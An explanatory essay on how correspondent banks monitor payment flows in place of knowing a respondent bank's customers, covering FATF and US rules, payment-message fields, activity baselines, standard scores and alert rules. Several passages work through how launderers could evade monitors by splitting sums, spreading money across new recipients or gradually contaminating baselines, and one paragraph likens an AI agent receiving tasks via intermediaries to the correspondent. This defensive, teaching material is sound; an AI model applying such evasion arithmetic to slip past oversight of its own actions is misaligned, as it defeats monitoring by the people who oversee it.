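# Payment-flow monitoring as a substitute for knowing a respondent bank's customers

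## Why a correspondent bank does not know whose money it moves

Correspondent banking is an arrangement in which one bank holds an account for another bank and carries out payments for it, often in a foreign currency. A bank with no presence abroad can use such an account to send its customers' money across borders. Large international banks typically provide the service to thousands of others, according to FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016). (The FATF, or Financial Action Task Force, is the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering.)

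A correspondent bank holds an account for another bank, the respondent, which uses it to send payments for people and companies the correspondent has never dealt with. Anti-money-laundering law ordinarily requires a bank to carry out customer due diligence: identifying a customer and learning what business it does, so that the bank can judge the customer's activity. A correspondent usually does this only for the respondent, not for the respondent's customers. Instead, it relies on payment-flow monitoring, which involves searching the payments for unusual activity and asking the respondent about what it finds.

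### One payment

Suppose a furniture maker in Accra owes $40,000 to an upholstery fabric supplier in Turkey. The company banks with a small Ghanaian bank, which holds its registration papers, knows its owners and sees its monthly wage payments. The supplier wants to be paid in dollars. The Ghanaian bank cannot pay dollars by itself, so it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York.

The furniture maker tells its bank to pay. The bank takes the equivalent in cedis from the company's account and sends a payment message to the New York bank. The New York bank takes $40,000 out of the Ghanaian bank's dollar account and credits the supplier's Turkish bank, going through another bank if the Turkish bank has no account there. The Turkish bank then credits the supplier. The New York bank has acted for its customer, the Ghanaian bank, and has had no dealings with the furniture maker or the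 supplier.

The message does carry names. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that issues guidance on banking practice, says in its guidelines *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026) that a respondent should include full and accurate information on both the originator (here the furniture maker) and the beneficiary (the fabric supplier), so that the correspondent can screen them against sanctions lists and monitor the payment. But names fall far short of due diligence, because the New York bank cannot tell from them who owns the furniture maker, whether $40,000 is a normal order of fabric, or whether the company makes furniture at all. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, describes the correspondent as the respondent's agent or conduit. Its *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022) states that a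 correspondent typically cannot verify the identity of the underlying parties or fully understand the transaction.

A payable-through account works differently because the respondent's customers use the correspondent's services directly, for instance by writing cheques on the account. Here the FATF does expect the correspondent to be able to identify the ultimate user. The correspondent must also satisfy itself that the respondent has done proper due diligence on those customers and can hand over the results on request. So the duty to identify a customer seems to depend on whether that customer can instruct the correspondent directly, and the furniture maker instructs only its own bank.

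### A bank behind the bank

The furniture maker could instead be in a town in northern Ghana, where the local savings bank has no dollar account anywhere. The savings bank has an account with the bank in Accra, which forwards its dollar payments through New York. Bankers call the savings bank a downstream or nested bank because it reaches the correspondent through the respondent's account.

The Accra bank is now in the position the New York bank was in before. It knows the savings bank but has never seen the furniture maker's papers. The New York bank is one step further away. Only the savings bank could vouch for the company, and the New York bank has no contract with it and may not know its name. If the New York bank wants to ask about the fabric order, the question has to go through the Accra bank to the savings bank, and the answer has to come back the same way.

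The Basel Committee calls downstream relationships an integral and generally legitimate part of correspondent banking, and the Wolfsberg Group gives the example of a regional savings bank that serves the local savings banks in its area. Supervisors worry that these relationships keep the correspondent from seeing whose payments it is handling. The Basel Committee wants respondents to disclose whether they have downstream banks, though a footnote says they need not list them. The FATF goes further, saying that the correspondent should understand where the downstream banks do business and have some way to detect any that the respondent has not disclosed.

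A correspondent would detect undisclosed downstream banks mostly from the payments. *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, a chapter of the manual that American bank examiners use, from the FFIEC (the council of US bank regulators), lists signs of such a bank. They include payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business, and totals and frequencies well above what the correspondent expected. In our example, the New York bank would have to infer that the savings bank exists from an unexpected rise in the Accra bank's payments.

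Under US law, a correspondent bank must find out whether other banks use a respondent's account if the respondent has an offshore licence or a licence from a country that the authorities have singled out for money-laundering concerns. It must also take reasonable steps to assess the risk, which can include learning who those other banks are. For other respondents, asking is optional.

### What the correspondent does have to know

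A correspondent bank must know a good deal about the respondent itself. Under the FATF guidance, it should verify the respondent's identity, understand who owns and controls it, and establish that it is not a shell bank, meaning a bank that has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and does not belong to a supervised group. It should look into the respondent's reputation, the quality of its supervision and any past investigation or penalty. It should also assess the respondent's controls against money laundering and confirm that someone independent audits them. For a riskier respondent, these checks can include interviews with compliance officers or a visit to the premises. The correspondent's senior management must approve the relationship before it begins.

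The correspondent also has to learn about the respondent's customers, but only by type. It asks which types of customers will use the account, in which markets, for what kinds of transactions, and in what number and value. The Wolfsberg Group wants the correspondent to write down these expectations, test whether they are reasonable, and review them throughout the relationship. This record is the expected-activity profile. For the Ghanaian bank, it might list about 3,000 payments a month, worth $60 million in total, mostly from importers to manufacturers in Turkey, China and the European Union.

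For ordinary customers, the Basel Committee insists that a bank can manage its risks only if it understands each customer's normal activity, and warns that a bank without that knowledge will probably fail to identify and report suspicious transactions. In correspondent banking the customer is another bank, so the normal activity the correspondent has to understand is the combined payments of all that bank's customers. The Committee attributes correspondents' exposure to money laundering partly to their limited information about the nature and purpose of the underlying payments.

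### The 2016 statement

By the mid-2010s, many banks were unsure whether regulators expected them to examine a respondent bank's customers as well as the respondent itself. The industry called this supposed duty "know your customer's customer". In June 2015 the FATF stated publicly that its standards contained no such duty. Banks asked for something more definite, and the FATF published guidance in October 2016. It wrote that the phrase had "created a lot of confusion". The standards do not require a financial institution to conduct due diligence on its customer's customers, and for correspondent banks in particular there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" that they do so.

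Under the guidance, the correspondent instead monitors the respondent's transactions for changes in the respondent's risk profile or in how well it applies its controls, for unusual activity, and for departures from the terms the two banks agreed. When it finds something, it requests information about the particular transaction, which may lead to questions about a particular customer. The FATF adds that asking about a customer in this way does not oblige the correspondent to carry out due diligence on that customer. The New York bank may therefore ask about the furniture maker, but only if a payment draws attention to it.

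The guidance is non-binding, but its position still holds after ten years. The Basel Committee's consolidated guidelines, published on 1 January 2026, repeat that correspondents are not generally required to conduct due diligence on respondents' customers, and cite the 2016 guidance as the authority. The Committee adds that a correspondent need not duplicate the customer data its respondent already stores. The FATF's own recent reform deals with the information that travels with a payment. It agreed changes to that standard in June 2025, and a year later it invited comments on guidance for implementing them (FATF, 2026). Fuller messages would give the New York bank more information about who is paying whom, but checking the furniture maker would still be left to its own bank.

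### The American rule

Most dollar correspondents are subject to US law. The governing regulation, 31 CFR 1010.610(a), is based on section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the anti-money-laundering statutes, gave the regulation its lasting form in *Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* (2006).

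The regulation requires a bank to assess the money-laundering risk of each foreign correspondent account and to apply controls reasonably designed to detect and report laundering. These must include a periodic review of the account's activity, thorough enough to establish whether it is consistent with what the bank has learned about the account's type, purpose and anticipated activity. FinCEN explained that the bank should check whether the nature and volume of the activity broadly fit expectations, and would not ordinarily have to scrutinize every transaction. FinCEN had noticed that a number of institutions already kept profiles of their correspondent accounts, and it thought these could serve as baselines for spotting unusual activity.

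If the Ghanaian bank's traffic doubles in a quarter, or a third of it starts going to a country the profile does not mention, a competent review should pick that up. The $40,000 payment for upholstery fabric fits the profile, but so would $40,000 paid between the same two companies against a false invoice, with no fabric supplied. A reviewer who compares the account as a whole with its profile can see that the respondent's business has changed, but can learn very little about one payment of ordinary size.

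After FinCEN first proposed the rule in 2002, some commenters feared that it would extend to the individuals behind an intermediary. One noted that a mutual fund can have thousands of shareholders, some of whom invest through foreign institutions. In the 2006 final rule, FinCEN replied that these commenters had misunderstood, because the risk assessment concerns the foreign institution and generally does not extend to its customers. If the review turns up activity that does not fit, the bank may need to look more closely. In its examiners' manual, the FFIEC likewise finds "no general requirement" in existing US regulations for due diligence on a foreign institution's customers.

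The narrower duty is still enforced. According to the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026), Bank of America admitted in October 2026 that it had failed to conduct due diligence for foreign institutions' correspondent accounts. The $1.2 billion penalty also covered other failings, so it does not show how large a penalty the correspondent failings alone would have brought. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued in the case, sets out the periodic review as current law. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that US regulators have proposed changing the general rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes so that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities.

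### Why regulators did not ask for more

The obvious obstacle to identifying respondvent banks' customers is their number. A correspondent that serves 2,000 banks with 100,000 customers each would have to keep 200 million files up to date, most of them on people who will never send a dollar abroad. Checking only the customers who do send dollars would require far fewer files, but it would still duplicate the work of the respondent, which already has a duty to check these customers and is far better placed to do it.

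Secrecy and privacy laws also limit what a correspondent can learn about a respondent's customers. Some countries still restrict banks from sending customers' names and balances abroad, and the Basel Committee complains that this hampers banking groups even when a subsidiary reports to its own head office. An unrelated bank in New York is unlikely to get easier access. The Committee also notes that what a correspondent can find out about a single transaction may depend on what the law permits, so these laws can hinder payment monitoring as well.

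A small respondent brings in modest fees. If a correspondent has to investigate that bank's customers, or fears a fine for not doing so, the cheapest course is to stop serving the respondent. The FATF uses "de-risking" for cases where banks end or restrict business with entire countries or classes of customer to avoid risk rather than manage it. It named confusion over whether banks must check their customers' customers as one cause, alongside low profits, the size of penalties, worries about reputation and the burden of conflicting rules. In some cases, it reported, banks left purely because the business was unprofitable. The 2016 guidance could therefore remove only part of the pressure to leave.

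The FATF was concerned that withdrawal defeats the purpose of the rules. If the New York bank drops the Ghanaian bank, the furniture maker still owes its supplier $40,000 and may send the money through an unsupervised dealer, where no bank or regulator can see the payment. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2016), which monitors the global financial system, also warned that withdrawal could exclude people from the financial system, reduce transparency and increase exposure to laundering. Even the threat of withdrawal can do damage, because a respondent may drop its own riskiest customers to avoid losing its correspondent.

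I would not read more into this reasoning than it contains.

The FATF argued that identifying all of a respondent's customers is unworkable and that insisting on it drives payments into less visible channels. It did not estimate how much crime monitoring finds, and it acknowledged that correspondent relationships rest on mutual trust, above all trust that the respondent applies its controls. If the respondent does not apply them, the correspondent has only the payments themselves to examine.

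An AI agent that accepts a task from another company's agent is in a similar position to the bank in New York. It may be able to identify the intermediary that passed the task on, but it does not know the upstream principal, the person, organisation or system on whose behalf the task was sent. If identifying that principal is impractical, can harmful tasks be caught by monitoring the pattern of tasks and questioning the intermediary?

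## What the payment data show and how a normal pattern is set

The New York bank judges the furniture maker's $40,000 by the message that came with it and by its own record of what the Ghanaian bank usually sends. The bank can notice only what the message shows about a single payment and what the record shows about thousands of them together.

### Inside a payment message

Most cross-border payment instructions travel over the network of Swift, a bank-owned cooperative. For decades, banks sent a customer's payment in a message called the MT103, which has numbered fields. Its replacement, the pacs.008, belongs to the ISO 20022 family of message standards and carries much the same information in labelled elements that software can read one by one. In the new message, the ordering customer is called the debtor, the beneficiary customer is called the creditor, and the banks are called agents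 (J.P. Morgan, 2024). The furniture maker is therefore the debtor and the fabric supplier is the creditor.

The table below matches the fields that matter most for monitoring. It draws on the field lists in Ria Money Transfer's *What is a Pacs 008 previously MT103* and a similar guide from ING.

| Content | MT103 field | pacs.008 element | Use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 20 | Message or instruction ID | Identifies the payment in a question to the respondent |
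| Date, currency and amount | 32A | Settlement date, settlement amount | Feeds the totals by day, month and currency |
| Amount the customer ordered | 33B | Instructed amount | Shows the size and currency before conversion and charges |
| Paying customer | 50a | Debtor | Allows sanctions screening and links payments by the same party |
| Paying customer's bank | 52a | Debtor agent | Can reveal a downstream bank |
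| Banks on the way | 56a | Intermediary agents | Shows the route |
| Recipient's bank | 57a | Creditor agent | Shows the country the money goes to |
| Recipient | 59a | Creditor | Shows whether the recipient is new or familiar |
| Note to the recipient | 70 | Remittance information | Gives the payer's stated reason, if there is one |
| Who pays the charges | 71A | Charge bearer | Adds little |

The New York bank receives the debtor's and creditor's names because each bank in the chain passes them on. Swift's *ISO 20022 Programme* (2020) shows the debtor's bank sending a pacs.008 message to the first intermediary, which sends one to the next, and so on until one reaches the creditor's bank.

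The debtor agent field, which identifies the debtor's bank, is the most useful one for finding downstream banks. If the savings bank in northern Ghana sends the payment through Accra, a properly completed message lists the savings bank as the debtor agent and the Accra bank as the sender. A correspondent can therefore count the payments in which the debtor agent is a bank other than the respondent. The pacs.008 also has room for up to three "previous instructing agents", banks that handled the payment earlier. The correspondent has to infer a downstream bank from unexpected volumes only if the respondent leaves that bank out of the message.

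Bank codes also help, because each contains two letters for the bank's country. Software can always use the code to place the fabric supplier's account in Turkey, even if someone has mistyped the supplier's address. But the company that owns the account may be registered in another country.

Information about the reason for the payment is much less dependable. Swift's *Preliminary Standards Release Guide 2006* (2005) lists the fields of the MT103+, a variant of the old message for fully automatic processing. The fields identifying both customers are mandatory, but the remittance information is optional and limited to four lines of 35 characters. The furniture maker might write "Invoice 4471, upholstery fabric" there or leave it empty, but would not attach the invoice itself.

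### What the message leaves out

No field gives the debtor's occupation or line of business. A company name such as "Golden Coast Trading" could belong to a tile importer or to a company that does no business.

The payment data also leave out the source of the money. Suppose someone deposited cedis worth $40,000 in cash into the furniture maker's account at the Accra branch yesterday. The Accra bank can see the deposit and ask about it. To the New York bank, the payment looks the same as one funded by a year of furniture sales.

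The correspondent also lacks the account's full history. An operating company pays wages, rent and electricity, while a company that exists only to pass money along often does not, but the New York bank sees only the dollar payments it carries itself. From those it can build a partial history. After a year, it might know that the furniture maker pays the same Turkish supplier about once a month, between $25,000 and $45,000 each time. This history is useful for customers who pay often, but a customer who has sent only one payment has no earlier payments to compare it with.

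A correspondent also cannot see payments that go through other correspondents. If the furniture maker has a second account at an Accra bank that uses a different correspondent, the New York bank sees only part of the company's dollar payments. A launderer with $10 million to move can send $2 million through each of five correspondents, and none of them will see the full amount.

Originator details can also be missing, false or meaningless, and the Basel Committee gives "one of my customers" as an example of a meaningless entry.

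### The end of the old format

Banks spent several years moving from the old format to ISO 20022. The MT103 ended for cross-border payments in November 2025. Swift reported that by August 2026 banks were sending more than 98% of payment instructions in the new format.

The new format mostly makes the same facts easier to process. BNY's *A Deep Dive on pacs.008* explains that the MT103 puts the date, currency and amount in one field, while the pacs.008 has separate elements for the date and the amount. The old format also allowed a customer's name and address to share one field. Separating them helps a monitor match payments from the same company, which it must do before it can build a history of that company.

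Addresses are the weak point in payment data. In *Structured ordering and beneficiary customer data in payments*, the Payments Market Practice Group (PMPG), an industry body, questions how software can find a country in a string of text. A company on Cuba Street in London, for example, has the name of a sanctioned country in its address. Counting lines or characters does not show whether a country is included, since a long entry may still lack one. The PMPG calls unstructured data a material barrier to building good surveillance tools.

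To fix this, the banks agreed in 2023 to abolish free-text addresses. From 14 November 2026, every address would need at least the town and country in their own elements. A sender could use a fully structured address, with separate elements for details such as the street and postcode, or a hybrid one, with up to two lines of free text for the rest.

On 27 August 2026, Swift postponed the rule because large parts of the industry, in every region, still could not comply. It set no new date but promised an update by December. Federal Reserve Financial Services delayed the matching changes to Fedwire, its system for large dollar payments, by a year to November 2027 (*Fedwire Funds Service's November 2026 release rescheduled to November 2027*, 2026). The Bank of England's *ISO 20022* page also gives November 2027 as the expected date for sterling, subject to confirmation.

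Swift's *Unstructured address data is being removed. Are you ready?* gives each address format's share of cross-border pacs.008 messages for October 2026. The June figures come from an earlier version of the page.

| Address format | Debtor, June | Debtor, October | Creditor, June | Creditor, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully structured | 23.5% | 25.3% | 18.5% | 21.9% |
| Hybrid | 11.7% | 23.2% | 6.4% | 14.8% |
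| Unstructured | 60.1% | 46.5% | 61.4% | 49.6% |
| No address | 4.7% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 13.6% |

Over four months, the share of unstructured addresses fell by about 14 percentage points for debtors and 12 for creditors, mostly because banks adopted hybrid addresses. But in October, software could read the country directly from the address of only 37% of creditors. For the others, a monitor has to extract the country from free text or fall back on the country of the creditor's bank. Swift says its figures are counts of formats and do not show whether an address is complete beyond the mandatory elements.

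The new format can also carry information that had no good place in the MT103, including a purpose code, which gives the reason for a payment in a short standard form. The Bank of England already requires purpose codes for property transactions and payments between financial institutions in CHAPS, the British system for large sterling payments. It plans to extend the requirement to all CHAPS payments in November 2027. Purpose codes would let a correspondent add up a respondent's payments for goods, for example, and compare the total with what the respondent has declared. But the payer or its bank chooses the code, and a launderer with a false invoice would choose the one for goods.

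Legal entity identifiers, which are unique codes for companies and other organisations, are more promising for matching parties. The Basel Committee notes that they help a correspondent identify the parties to a transfer unambiguously. Two spellings of the furniture maker's name would then no longer look like two companies. The New York bank still could not learn from any of these additions where the furniture maker got its money.

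### Building the expected-activity profile

When a correspondent opens an account, it has no payments to study, so it bases the first expected-activity profile on what it learned in due diligence about the respondent's customers and markets. Any downstream banks also belong in the profile. The Basel Committee suggests looking at their number, their type and whether they are in the respondent's own country, which the respondent presumably knows best.

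The correspondent needs to check the respondent's forecast, because a bank that intends to carry laundered money can declare a high volume. It can compare the forecast with the respondent's published accounts. If a bank with $300 million in assets and mostly retail customers expects to send $2 billion a month abroad, the correspondent should ask who will be sending the money.

After a year or two, past payments can replace much of the forecast. They show how much the totals vary, which a declaration seldom does, and they show seasonal patterns. For example, Ghanaian importers might pay more in September and October, when shops stock up for Christmas. Monitoring against a single monthly figure would flag this increase as suspicious every year.

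A correspondent can also compare a respondent's payments with those of similar banks. The Basel Committee allows banks to build risk profiles for categories of customers as well as for individual ones, so a correspondent could group Ghanaian banks of similar size and clientele. Suppose the Accra bank's payments rise by 30% in a quarter. If payments by the rest of the group rise by 25%, most of the increase probably comes from the Ghanaian economy. If the others' payments do not grow at all, the correspondent has reason to ask the Accra bank why its payments rose. The comparison works best where the correspondent serves many comparable banks. In a small country it may serve only two, and one of those may be the only bank that finances gold exports, which would make their payments hard to compare.

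Some expectations come from agreements between the two banks. The FFIEC notes that a correspondent may sign one with the respondent that limits volumes, types of transaction and third parties' use of the account. Even a small payment that breaks one of these limits departs from the profile.

The profile also has to change over time. The Wolfsberg Group describes a feedback loop in which due diligence informs monitoring and the results go into the next review of the respondent. If the Ghanaian bank acquires a competitor, its old profile will trigger alerts every month until someone revises it.

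### Comparing actual payments with the profile

The simplest comparison is of value and count, which are more useful together than separately. The Ghanaian bank's profile is 3,000 payments a month worth $60 million, an average of $20,000 each. Suppose it sends 3,100 payments worth $90 million the next month. General growth in business is an unlikely explanation because the count has hardly changed. The additional $30 million may come from the 100 extra payments, at an average of $300,000 each, and a reviewer can look for them.

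If a respondent that has always sent dollars starts to send large amounts of sterling, it may have taken on new customers or a different kind of business. It may also have lost another correspondent that used to handle its sterling, which is a reason to ask about the change and possibly a warning sign.

For countries, the correspondent compares shares of the total. If 12% of the Ghanaian bank's money suddenly goes to the United Arab Emirates, which its profile does not list, the pattern is unusual even though the monthly total may be normal. The FFIEC's manual mentions a similar mismatch, in which payments involve customers, industries or products that are not usually part of the respondent's business.

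Counterparty concentration is the extent to which the money goes to a few recipients. One measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all recipients. If 1,000 recipients receive equal amounts, each share is 0.001 and the index is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001. If a new recipient then receives 10% of the money and the original 1,000 share the rest equally, the index rises to 0.1² + 1,000 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.011, about eleven times as high, even if the total paid is unchanged.

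The correspondent needs to track each downstream bank's payments separately, because each bank brings its own customers. If it adds up payments by debtor agent, it can see that the savings bank has grown from 2% of the Accra bank's business to 20%. The total alone might not show this growth if payments from the Accra bank's own customers fell at the same time.

### The standard score

All these comparisons need some idea of how much variation is normal. A 10% rise means little for a bank whose totals regularly go up and down by 15%, and a good deal for one whose totals barely move. The standard score takes this into account:

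z = (observed − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is the average of past monthly totals, and the standard deviation measures how far a typical month lies from that average. A month's score is the number of standard deviations its total lies above the mean, so an average month scores 0. If the monthly totals follow a normal distribution, a score of 3 or more occurs by chance in about one month in 740.

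Take an invented respondent much larger than the Ghanaian bank. It sends $2.0 billion a month on average, with a standard deviation of $120 million. A criminal group starts to launder $60 million a month through it. In an otherwise average month, the correspondent observes $2.06 billion:

z = (2,060 − 2,000) / 120 = 0.5

Nearly a third of months without any laundering score at least that high. If the correspondent sets its alarm at z = 3, the monthly total has to reach $2.36 billion to trigger it. In a month with average legitimate payments, that would take $360 million of laundering.

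The laundering could trigger an alarm by chance. If legitimate payments are at least $300 million above average in some month, the criminal money pushes the total over the alarm threshold. On the same assumption about the distribution, this happens in about one month in 160. Over a year, the chance of even one alarm is about 7%, while $720 million of criminal money goes through. A reviewer who followed up such an alarm would find mostly legitimate payments behind the unusual total.

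The same $60 million would stand out at the Ghanaian bank because it would double the monthly total. Even if that bank's payments varied by $9 million from month to month, the score would be 6.7. So a correspondent that watches totals is much more likely to catch a given sum at a small respondent than at a large one, and a launderer who understands this will prefer the large one.

Combining several months makes the laundering somewhat easier to detect, because the extra $60 million a month accumulates while the random ups and downs partly cancel out. If the months are independent of each other, the score for the combined total of n months is 0.5 × √n, which reaches 3 after 36 months, when $2.16 billion has been laundered. This calculation treats the $2.0 billion average as exact, but the correspondent has to estimate it from past months. An average of 24 months typically has an error of about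 $24 million, which would keep the score below 2.5 however long the correspondent waited. The extra $60 million is also only 3% of the respondent's payments, so 3% growth in its legitimate business would produce the same totals.

### The same money at the level of the party

Suppose the $60 million goes to four companies that have never received a payment through this account, $15 million each. The respondent's total still scores 0.5. But if the respondent normally sends 20,000 payments a month, averaging $100,000, each of the four has received 150 times the average payment. Sorting the month's new recipients by amount would put these four at the top of the list.

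The standard score cannot be calculated for a company with no past payments, because its mean and standard deviation are both zero and the formula would divide by zero. The correspondent can instead compare the company with other new recipients. If new recipients get $80,000 on average in their first month, with a standard deviation of $200,000, a company that gets $15 million in its first month scores about 75. These amounts are far from normally distributed, so the correspondent should not convert the score into a probability, but $15 million is still extreme for a new recipient.

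The launderers could respond by dividing the money among 600 companies, at $100,000 each. Each would look like an ordinary new recipient, with a score of 0.1. But the respondent would have 600 more new recipients than usual. If it normally has about 1,500 a month, give or take 100, the number of new recipients would score 6. To keep that score down too, the launderers would have to add the companies gradually or route the money through firms that already trade with the respondent's customers. Either would take time and money.

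Payments that go unnoticed in one comparison can be obvious in another, so monitoring systems apply separate rules to individual parties. The correspondent can apply these rules without knowing the customers, but it needs names and account numbers accurate enough to show who has been paid before.

### When the laundering is already in the baseline

The calculations so far assume that the correspondent measured its baseline while the respondent's payments were clean. Suppose instead that the group was already laundering $60 million every month. The correspondent then records a mean of $2.06 billion, and since the extra amount is constant, the standard deviation stays at $120 million. The next average month, laundering included, gives

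z = (2,060 − 2,060) / 120 = 0

The correspondent's baseline now includes the laundering. If the group doubles its business to $120 million a month, the score rises to 0.5, instead of the 1.0 that a clean baseline would have given. If the laundering stops, the score falls to −0.5, so a month without laundering looks slightly more unusual than a month with it.

Irregular laundering raises the standard deviation as well as the average. If the group sends $180 million every third month and nothing in between, it still averages $60 million a month, but the standard deviation of the monthly totals rises to about $147 million. An alarm set at z = 3 then requires a monthly total of about $2.5 billion. In a month of average legitimate business, the group could launder about $500 million before reaching that total, compared with $360 million under a clean baseline.

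The party-level comparison also becomes less effective. The four recipients who stood out as new are now long-standing counterparties with a steady record of $15 million a month. A rule that flags new recipients will miss them, and so will one that compares each recipient with its own past.

Regularly updating a baseline can let laundering into it, even if it was clean to begin with. If the correspondent always compares the current month with the previous twelve, and the group increases its laundering by $10 million every month, the twelve-month average lags about $65 million behind the current month and the score stays at about 0.5. After three years the group is laundering $360 million a month. In an average month, that amount would have triggered an alarm under the original baseline, but the updated baseline has risen with the laundering. A correspondent can guard against this by keeping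 an old baseline alongside the current one, though it then has to explain every legitimate change since the old one was set.

In a new relationship, the baseline is at particular risk of including criminal payments, because the correspondent has only the first months of payments to treat as normal. The respondent may have brought its criminal customers with it from another correspondent. In its general guidance on customers, the Basel Committee tells banks to consider whether a customer's previous bank asked it to close its account over concerns about illicit activity. Long-running laundering has the same effect on the baseline in older relationships. Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled suspicious money for years, and a correspondent that set its baseline during those years would have counted that money as normal.

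The correspondent cannot tell steady laundering from steady business using the respondent's monthly totals alone, so it needs other information. A comparison with similar banks may show that $15 million a month to a single recipient is unusual, unless criminals use those banks too. Due diligence may show that the respondent never mentioned a customer with that sort of business. Otherwise the correspondent can ask the respondent who the four recipients are, but it first needs a reason to pick them out of the thousands in its records.

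## How rules and models choose which payments to flag

The four companies that received $15 million each were easy to spot once someone had added up the payments to each recipient. Monitoring software identifies messages about the same party, adds up that party's payments and applies rules to them. At some banks, it also runs a statistical model. These checks usually happen after the money has gone. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a Swift Institute study that drew on 63 interviews, found that the vast majority of systems process past payments in batches.

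### Matching names and account numbers

The New York bank has to link all the furniture maker's payments before it can follow the company almost as it would a customer.

An account number combined with a bank code is the most reliable link, because it rarely varies between messages. But a company can have accounts at several banks, and a launderer can open new ones. Names link payments across accounts, though people spell them differently. "Golden Coast Trading Ltd", "Golden Coast Trdg Limited" and "M/s Golden Coast Trading" may all refer to the same company.

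If the software splits one party into several, each appears to handle less money than the party actually does. A company that receives $9 million a month under three spellings becomes three recipients of $3 million each, and a rule with a $5 million limit flags none of them. Each new spelling also looks like a new recipient, which causes false alarms. If the software merges two parties into one, it can mistake a new party's payments for those of an established company with a similar name, and it can flag an honest company because of someone else's payments.

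Schoinas, Guinard and colleagues (2025), in *Normalisation of SWIFT Message Counterparties with Feature Extraction and Clustering*, measured both errors on about 43,000 entries from real Swift messages. After they removed duplicates and all digits, including account numbers, 2,552 lines remained. They read these and found 1,668 parties.

The simplest method grouped lines that had the same first two words. It scored 80% on recall, which falls when the software splits one party across groups, and 56% on precision, which falls when it merges different parties. The best method compared whole entries for similar spelling and shared words, and scored 77% on both. It did better because it made fewer wrong merges, though it split parties slightly more often.

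Schoinas and colleagues counted a company with two addresses as two parties, which a money-laundering investigator might not want. Their method also compares every entry with every other, so the computation grows quickly with the number of entries. They estimate that a large bank's messages would require hundreds of billions of comparisons.

### Rules for six warning signs

Most banks rely mainly on rules. According to Redhead, they choose the rules based on "industry lore" about criminal behaviour and their assessment of their own risks. The table shows how a correspondent could turn six warning signs into tests, and gives an innocent explanation for each sign.

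| Warning sign | Test on the payment data | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden volume | A party's last 7 days far exceed its usual week over 180 days | A seasonal order |
| New counterparties | A party pays more than a set number of new recipients within a set number of days | A change of suppliers |
| Higher-risk country | A party's bank or address is in a country on the correspondent's list | An aid agency working there |
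| Money passing straight through | A party receives a sum and sends nearly all of it on within days | A commodity broker |
| Shell company | Many companies share an address, or a company pays large round sums to unrelated trades | An accountant's office that serves as the registered address |
| Undisclosed downstream bank | The debtor agent is neither the respondent nor a bank it has declared | A recent takeover |

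In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the test for new recipients as a typical bank rule. They work at OCBC, a Singapore bank whose newer system includes the comparison of 7 days with 180 days.

A correspondent must handle both the payment into an account and the payment out to recognise it as a pass-through account. Tariq and Hassani (2026), in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, give the example of shell companies using such accounts to obscure where money came from. A correspondent that cannot see a company's wage or rent payments can still look for shared addresses, and Schoinas and colleagues suggest adapting their method to group parties by address.

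If a message does not name the debtor's bank, a rule can check for other signs of a downstream bank. One sign is a single debtor account that pays hundreds of recipients in unrelated trades, as a savings bank's customers would collectively.

Redhead also says that correspondent banks often watch for payments involving known or suspected criminals. This method requires no expected-activity profile, but it finds only people whom someone has already identified.

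### One rule and five payments

The following rule looks for new recipients of large sums and sets a lower limit for higher-risk countries:

```
for each payment p:
    r     = the matched recipient of p
    total = sum paid to r in the 30 days up to and including p
    age   = days since the first payment to r

    if the country of r's bank is on the higher-risk list:
        limit = 100,000
    else:
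        limit = 250,000

    if age <= 90 and total >= limit:
        raise an alert on r
```

Suppose the Ghanaian bank sends these five payments in March:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Age in days | 30-day total | Limit | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Fabric supplier, Turkey | $40,000 | 700 | $40,000 | $250,000 | No |
| 4 March | Cement exporter, higher-risk country | $180,000 | 0 | $180,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
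| 5 March | Toolmaker, Germany | $140,000 | 0 | $140,000 | $250,000 | No |
| 19 March | The same toolmaker | $140,000 | 14 | $280,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| 20 March | Grain trader, Switzerland | $900,000 | 800 | $900,000 | $250,000 | No |

The toolmaker triggers an alert only because the software matched its two payments. If the Ghanaian bank had spelled the name differently on 19 March, the software might have treated the toolmaker as another new recipient, with a total of $140,000. The grain trader receives the largest payment, but the rule doesn't flag it because the trader has been receiving money for more than two years. A separate rule for sudden volume might flag it.

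Suppose the cement and the tools are real, and launderers bought the grain trader last year. The rule has then raised two false alarms and missed the laundering. None of its inputs would have distinguished these cases.

### Where to set the limit

The $250,000 limit in the example is arbitrary, and real limits can be nearly arbitrary too. Redhead reports that banks test proposed limits on past payments and try to balance the risks covered against the number of alerts. Banks get little guidance from the authorities on what to look for, and one specialist called the process "a shot in the dark". Banks in the United States tend to use many rules with wide limits, partly because their regulators are assertive, while Swiss banks use more narrowly targeted rules.

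A correspondent can make limits less arbitrary by grouping similar respondents. A single limit of $250,000 might produce hundreds of alerts a month at a bank that finances gold exports and none at a bank for small shopkeepers. The correspondent could instead set each group's limit at the amount that only 1% of new recipients exceed, which might be $4 million for the gold banks and $60,000 for the shopkeepers' banks. But such a limit would flag about 1% of new recipients even if none were criminals, and laundering already in the group's payments could raise it, as it raises a baseline.

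Banks also test a limit by sampling cases on both sides of it, a practice called above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Suppose the New York bank reviews 200 alerts on recipients with totals between $250,000 and $300,000, and 200 recipients who triggered no alert, with totals between $200,000 and $250,000. If reviewers find 12 suspicious cases above the limit and 11 below, recipients just below it are about as risky as those just above, and the bank should consider lowering the limit. If they find none on either side, the bank might raise the limit.

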